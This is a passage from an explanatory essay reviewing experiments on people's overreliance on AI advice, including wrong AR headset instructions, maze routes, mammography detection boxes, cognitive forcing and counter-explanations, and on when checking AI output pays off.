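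Wrong advice misled more people in a study for a University of Vienna master's thesis, *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026). Eighteen people operated a laboratory machine for mixing juices while wearing an augmented-reality headset, which displays text and markers over the wearer's view of the room. An assistant based on a large language model gave them instructions, and a correct manual was visible beside the chat window. In the first of three tasks, the assistant gave plausible but wrong instructions for 3 of the 16 steps, and 11 people (61%) followed at least one of them.

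These people did not spend less time looking at the manual, which suggests that they hadn't simply neglected to check. The table also includes 18 people from an earlier study with the same machine, in which the assistant's instructions were highly accurate.

| First task | Time on the manual | Time on the chat | Manual's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate instructions | 151 s | 224 s | 40% |
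| Three wrong instructions, followed none | 289 s | 291 s | 50% |
| Three wrong instructions, followed at least one | 333 s | 365 s | 48% |

People who received wrong instructions looked at the manual for about twice as long as those who received accurate ones. The two studies used different participants, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it resembles Sun and colleagues' finding that wrong advice led participants to go back to the evidence. Among people who received wrong instructions, however, those who were misled looked at the manual for at least as long as those who were not.

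The number of wrong instructions people followed was almost unrelated to the time they spent on the manual (ρ = −0.10) or the chat window (ρ = −0.13). These estimates are very rough because there were so few participants. The true correlation with time on the manual could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4.

Total time spent looking at the manual may also be the wrong measure. Finding an error required looking at the right line at the right moment, perhaps for a few seconds in a task that took many minutes. People also needed the manual for steps where the assistant was correct, or because an earlier mistake had confused them. Measuring gaze on the manual during the three wrong steps would have been a much better test.

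Rejc interprets attention to the manual as verification and reports less of it among people who trusted the AI more. The correlation was modest (ρ = −0.33) and was based on three measurements from each of the 18 people. In the earlier study with accurate instructions, trust and gaze were not significantly related in any task.

Reported trust was more closely related to following wrong instructions (ρ = 0.59) than gaze was. But people gave this rating after the task, when some had discovered the errors. Trust fell sharply among those who followed none of the wrong instructions, from 2.98 to 2.17 on a five-point scale, and only slightly among the others, from 3.14 to 2.92. So the correlation may arise partly because people who caught the assistant's mistakes lost trust in it, rather than because trusting people failed to look for mistakes.

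### Looking without seeing, deciding without looking

Rejc also counted people as overreliant if they compared a wrong instruction with the manual and followed it anyway. Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist who studies automation, and his colleagues found the same behaviour in experiments with an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. Some participants accepted a wrong diagnosis even though they had called up the readings that contradicted it. An eye tracker could confirm that such people had looked at the readings, but could not show why they accepted the diagnosis.

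Comparing how people look at different evidence can help show whether they noticed a conflict. One group could see readings that contradict the diagnosis, and another could see readings that fit it. If people look longer at the contradictory readings, or go back to them more often, at least some of them have noticed the conflict, even if they then accept the diagnosis. If both groups look at their readings in the same way, people may have missed the conflict. The comparison uses group averages, so it can't show whether a particular person noticed, and someone who notices a contradiction at once may not need a second look.

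Missing fixations are just as hard to interpret. A physician who knows the right dose may ignore the AI's reasons because she doesn't intend to use them. If researchers counted only the areas she skipped, she would look careless, even though she hasn't trusted the system. People can also notice things slightly away from where they are looking, as some participants in the chocolate experiments probably did.

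### Combining gaze with choices

Eye movements are more informative when researchers also record the person's decision, particularly if they know which piece of evidence exposes the false explanation. They can then sort decisions by whether the person looked at that evidence.

| | Followed the false explanation | Rejected it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not look at the evidence against it | Accepted it unchecked, checked something else, or already believed the same | Relied on her own knowledge, or distrusts the system in general |
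| Looked at the evidence against it | Missed the contradiction, or gave the AI more weight | Probably noticed the contradiction, or had already decided |

Researchers could not distinguish the rows using choices alone. Asking participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice would help resolve some of the remaining ambiguities.

Written explanations need more detailed records than a highlighted picture does. The experiments on false arguments by Danry and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues did not track people's eyes, and Warren and colleagues recorded which documents people opened but not what they read in them. Suppose the mail program writes a paragraph about the suspicious message, one sentence of which is false, and links to a page on the bank's website that contradicts it. A study would have to record:

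- whether the customer's eyes reached the false sentence, and whether she went back to reread it;
- whether she opened the bank's page, and whether she scrolled as far as the relevant passage;
- how long she looked at that passage, and whether she then returned to the explanation;
- what she remembered of the passage when asked after her decision.

The researchers would need a laboratory eye tracker and wider line spacing than usual to distinguish which sentence the customer was looking at. They would also need to combine the tracker's data with a record of what was on the screen, because the same eye position corresponds to different content after the customer scrolls or opens another page.

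Rereading is as ambiguous as dwell time, since people go back to a sentence when they doubt it and also when it is badly written. The researchers could address this by giving everyone the same explanation and varying the evidence. One group would find a page on the bank's website that contradicts the false sentence, and the other would find a page that confirms it. If people who had opened the contradicting page went back to the sentence more often, its wording could not be the reason.

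## Why do people stop checking too soon, and what makes them check further?

A customer who investigated every message that her mail program flags would catch more of its mistakes, but the time she spent might cost her more than the mistakes would. A check pays when

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a thorough check takes a user one minute and finds 70% of the AI's errors, and each undetected error loses her 20 minutes. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a check saves her 0.1 × 0.7 × 20 = 1.4 minutes on average, which is more than the minute it takes. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a check saves only 0.7 minutes, so it is rational for her to accept the advice unchecked, even though that is still uncritical trust.

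She could also look only at the evidence that the explanation mentions. Suppose this costs 0.2 and finds 25% of the errors.

| Average saving minus cost | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 0 | 0 |
| Only the evidence in the explanation | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Thorough check | 0.40 | −0.30 |

With the more accurate AI, narrow checking is her best choice. It becomes a mistake when the explanation leads her to overestimate what a quick look can find. If she believes a quick look finds nearly every error, a thorough check will seem pointless even when it would be worth the effort.

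The rule ignores the chance that a check can lead her to reject correct advice, and she can only guess most of the numbers it uses. The loss may also fall on someone else, such as a doctor's patient, and then the amount of checking that suits the doctor may be too little for the patient.

Counting every accepted error as overreliance judges a decision by how it turned out, which Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld call an "outcome-graded" standard in *In Search of Verifiability*. They imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI predicts repayment. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By this standard, accepting the advice was appropriate in the first case and overreliance in the second, though nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, by which people should accept advice when they can expect the AI to do better than they would. If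 the AI is right 99.999% of the time and the person 60%, the person should accept its advice, even if it later turns out to be wrong.

This standard still leaves out the effort of checking. Anyone who says people checked too little assumes that some amount of checking would have been enough. Under the cost rule, that amount depends on how accurate the AI is and how much harm an error would do.

### Do people weigh the cost of checking?

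Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people make roughly this trade-off, though not necessarily consciously. They tested this in five online experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right for 80% of the mazes, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies (83.5%).

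In some conditions, the AI also showed its route. When its exit was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so the explanation was false about the maze, and anyone who traced the route could see the error.

| Comparison | Change in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium mazes instead of easy ones, no route shown | +3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Highlighted route instead of none, easy mazes | −0.16 | −2.17 to 1.68 |
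| Highlighted route instead of none, medium mazes | −0.92 | −2.08 to 0.31 |
| Highlighted route instead of none, hard mazes | −1.74 | −2.76 to −0.89 |
| Highlighted route instead of a written one, medium mazes | −1.63 | −2.78 to −0.56 |
| Highlighted route instead of a written one, hard mazes | −1.63 | −2.57 to −0.69 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, hard mazes | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.41 |

The changes are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points. A minus sign means people accepted fewer wrong exits.

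Without a highlighted route, people accepted far more of the AI's wrong exits in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighted routes clearly reduced overreliance only in hard mazes (50 by 50). Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that tracing the AI's route takes much less effort than solving a large maze, but no less than solving a small one. However, the intervals for the routes' effect in easy and medium mazes are wide and overlap with the one for hard mazes, so the evidence that routes helped in hard mazes is stronger than the evidence that they helped more there than in smaller ones.

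Routes written out as directions ("left, up, right") were more laborious to follow, and people who saw them accepted more wrong exits than people who saw highlighted routes. The directions made no detectable difference compared with showing no route at all. If the mere presence of an explanation made people more trusting, the directions should have increased overreliance. (The group with written directions took part separately from the groups it was compared with, so the participants may have differed in other ways.)

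In a small follow-up, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit, although each was shown only about three. The result shows that people reject advice once they know it is wrong, but the color change isn't a practical remedy, because an AI that could mark its own mistakes could also correct them.

The bonus experiment is the best evidence that people had been saving effort. Its 114 participants earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong exits in the 50-cent half. A bonus doesn't make a maze easier, so people could also have caught those extra errors for 1 cent. The test covered only wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the bonus also led people to reject right ones.

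In the last experiment, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with the suggestion and a route explaining it for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. They were apparently willing to give up credits for explanations that saved them work.

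These results fit the idea that the effort of checking affects whether people do it, but the experiments did not record how people checked. Someone who accepted a wrong exit may never have tried to trace the route, or may have started and given up. The highlighted routes were also unusually helpful because they made the AI's mistake visible. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos says developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task by hand.

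### When does an explanation make an answer easier to verify?

Fok and Weld claim more broadly that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. They compare the maze with mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to confirm. An AI that finds a route saves the person a long search, and she only has to trace the route to check it.

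Researchers sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the answer, and by whether people using the AI did better than both the AI alone and people alone. People using the AI did better than both in all five tasks with verifiable explanations, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also did better than both when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

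The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. They also set a high standard, since an explanation can improve people's decisions without making them better than the AI's. Many of the studies in Müller's review found some benefit from saliency maps, even though these usually don't let people verify anything.

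Being able to verify an answer is also a matter of degree, as Fok and Weld acknowledge. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that goes through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has none. A route to one exit does little to show which of three exits is nearest, because people would need the shortest routes to all three. In some tasks, such as predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend, nobody can verify the answer in advance, whatever the explanation.

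The claim needs the most care when explanations are false, because people can check the reason and think they have checked the answer. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, so a reader who looks only at the highlighted words will think the verdict is confirmed, but the rest of the review says the film was terrible. People can also make the opposite mistake. When an AI is right for the wrong reason, they may reject its answer along with its reason, as many did when a box marked the wrong chocolate bar. Even if they avoid this mistake, they have to solve the problem from the beginning, so the explanation has saved them no time.

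Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's computation largely irrelevant for a single decision. An invented justification can be as useful as a real one if it lets the person confirm the answer. That seems right, but someone who uses the same system for months also needs to learn where it tends to fail, and unfaithful explanations can mislead her about that.

### Why people stop searching after checking a highlight

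The time and effort that checking takes don't fully explain why people check narrowly, because a highlight also affects attention directly. Attentional tunnelling means concentrating on one place, such as an area marked by a cue, for so long or so exclusively that one neglects the rest. Much of the evidence comes from mammography, where computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas that may contain a cancer.

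In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) and in Kunar's earlier experiments, people without medical training learned to recognise a few cancers and then searched mammograms for them. In the earlier experiments, they found more cancers when a red box marked the right place. When the box was in the wrong place, they missed more cancers than people who had no boxes. A bright outline draws people's eyes whether or not they want to look at it, and if they find no cancer inside it, they may treat that as the result of their whole search.

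But people in those experiments also missed more cancers when the software failed to mark anything. A missing box can't capture attention, so tunnelling can't be the whole explanation. These people seem to have relied on the software to find cancers. In the chocolate experiments, by contrast, people were no less likely to look at the fault when the box was missing.

People also stop sooner when there is rarely anything to find. Kunar describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. In a later eye-tracking study, people searching for rare targets made fewer eye movements and more often never looked at the target. People also want more evidence before they report a rare target. Stopping earlier makes some sense because the search is less likely to find anything,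 but it is dangerous when the rare target is a cancer.

Finding something can also end a search. Radiologists speak of "satisfaction of search" when someone reading an image finds one abnormality, stops looking and misses a second. A few people did this in the related chocolate study in which the AI highlighted only some of the faults. Someone reading a chatbot's argument could likewise find one error and not look for others. An empty highlight is different because the person has found nothing.

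People may also believe that they have searched more than they have. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* cites evidence that people remember poorly where they have already looked, even after examining a scene for only three seconds. Simple feedback showing them where they had looked did not help.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

If people accept advice because they never think about the case, making them think first should help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people online. Participants saw a picture of a meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with one that had a similar flavour but fewer carbohydrates. They had about ten options for each choice.

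A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so it left that ingredient off the list and suggested replacing another. People could have noticed the omission by comparing the list with the picture.

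In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to request the suggestion. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing" and found no significant differences between them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
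| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: chose the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| All meals: chose the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: chose the best replacement too | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. On the full answer, which included the replacement, the reduction from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant.

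With cognitive forcing, people did no better over all meals than when they saw the suggestion at once. They caught more of the AI's errors, so they must have lost about as much on the meals where its advice was right. The AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals, so the figures in the table imply that people chose the right ingredient for about 72% of the meals with right advice when they saw it at once, and for about 67% with cognitive forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise say that cognitive forcing reduced reliance on correct advice, and they suggest that it works by making reliance on the AI more laborious.

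The reduction in overreliance suggests that some people had accepted wrong advice without thinking much about the meal. But people without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. If the group that answered first was typical of the three, many of its members must have found the right ingredient alone and then switched to the AI's wrong one. They had looked at the evidence and were persuaded to go against it, and making people think first can't prevent that.

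Buçinca and colleagues also report that cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort. When the advice was wrong, these people's accuracy on the full answer rose from 2% to 11%. Other people's accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. On the choice of ingredient alone, both groups improved by a similar amount (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the difference between them is less clear than the conclusion suggests. Participants found the systems with cognitive forcing more complex, and the more they trusted or liked a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong.

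Looking at a picture before seeing the software's advice can also counteract tunnelling. In Kunar's second experiment, people missed fewer cancers overall when they searched each mammogram before the software's boxes appeared than when the boxes were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. The software gave the same information in both conditions, so showing the boxes from the start must have interfered with the search. The overall figure combines cases where the boxes were correct, wrong or missing, so it doesn't show that people did better in each case.

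A first search can become careless if people know that help is coming. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image before the software's marks appeared than when they had no software. Letting people choose whether to display the boxes has a different drawback, since Kunar's participants did so in only 34% of trials.

### Counterarguments and pauses when trust is high

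Making people slow down for every decision takes time even when the AI's advice is right. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore intervened only when people's trust was very high or very low. Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose one of four diagnoses for fictional patients. On each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw a simulated AI's advice and then answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

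Trust was clearly linked to behaviour here. When the AI contradicted doctors, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The doctors rated their trust before making these decisions, whereas most experiments ask for ratings at the end. The ratings may still partly reflect differences between people, since someone who generally trusts machines will give higher ratings and accept more advice.

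When trust was above 8, some participants saw a counter-explanation, in which GPT-4o gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. Overreliance at these moments fell by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. The sum of the rates of accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice fell by 19% to 36%, so people didn't simply start rejecting more advice of both kinds. Counter-explanations helped less when they accompanied every problem, perhaps because people stopped reading them carefully.

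A counterargument addresses narrow checking by pointing people to evidence that a supporting explanation leaves out. This may be why giving people arguments for and against an answer helped in Palod and colleagues' study. Links to sources also reduced the acceptance of wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but they provide such evidence only to people who open them.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a ten-second pause after the advice appeared on the science questions. When trust was high, the pause reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. It gave people no new evidence, so they must have been able to catch these errors in the advice from the start but accepted it too hastily. This is fairly direct evidence that they accepted the advice uncritically, even though everyone had already thought about the question once.

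When trust was below 5, the AI gave a supporting explanation instead. People then rejected correct advice 13% to 31% less often, and the sum of both error rates fell by 9% to 38%. GPT-4o wrote a convincing argument for whatever answer the AI had given, so some of the explanations argued for wrong answers. For distrustful readers, the explanations apparently did more good than harm. But some of the benefit may have come from making participants wait 15 seconds before they could answer. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown for ten seconds before the advice, didn't help people with low trust.

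The approach also worked in a 60-person study with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. When people's trust was high, overreliance was 42.4% with counter-explanations and 56.4% without them. When trust was low, people rejected 44.4% of correct advice with supporting explanations and 65.1% without them.

These comparisons cover only moments of high or low trust, and an intervention can change who reaches such moments later in the session. The groups may therefore have differed in more than the explanations they saw, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. Outside the laboratory, a system would also have to know how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods of estimating trust from earlier decisions, but none was good at recognising when trust was high or low. They also point out that high trust may be justified if the AI is much better at the task than its user.

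### Training and reminders that the AI can be wrong

Research on medical diagnosis, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, found that intervening at the time of a decision was more effective than educating doctors about common errors in thinking, although teaching people in advance would take less time. Information about the system doesn't reliably help. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* compared seven conditions that differed in how accurate the software was and whether people knew this, and found that people made worse decisions when they were told more about the software.

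Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested warnings about misplaced boxes. In their first experiment, 40 people without medical training each searched 400 mammograms, half of which contained a mass. Of the mammograms with a mass, 60% had a box on the mass, 20% had a box elsewhere, and 20% had no box. Half of the participants read beforehand that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The two groups relied on the boxes to a similar extent.

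In a second experiment, one group received a stronger warning and was told to ignore the boxes, while the other group was told to use them. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms. They still benefited from correct boxes as much as before, so the warning did not make them reject correct advice. Some of the difference between the groups may have come from encouraging the other group to rely on the boxes.

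People benefited even from boxes they had been told to ignore. Kunar and Watson had expected this, because a bright box attracts attention anyway and makes a cancer inside it easy to see. The warning mattered when people found no cancer in a box and had to decide whether to keep searching. A definite instruction changed that decision, but a general reminder that the software makes mistakes did not.

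The instruction was less successful in a third experiment, where only 10% of the mammograms contained a target. People raised fewer false alarms but missed as many cancers as before. In real screening, under 1% of cases have cancer.
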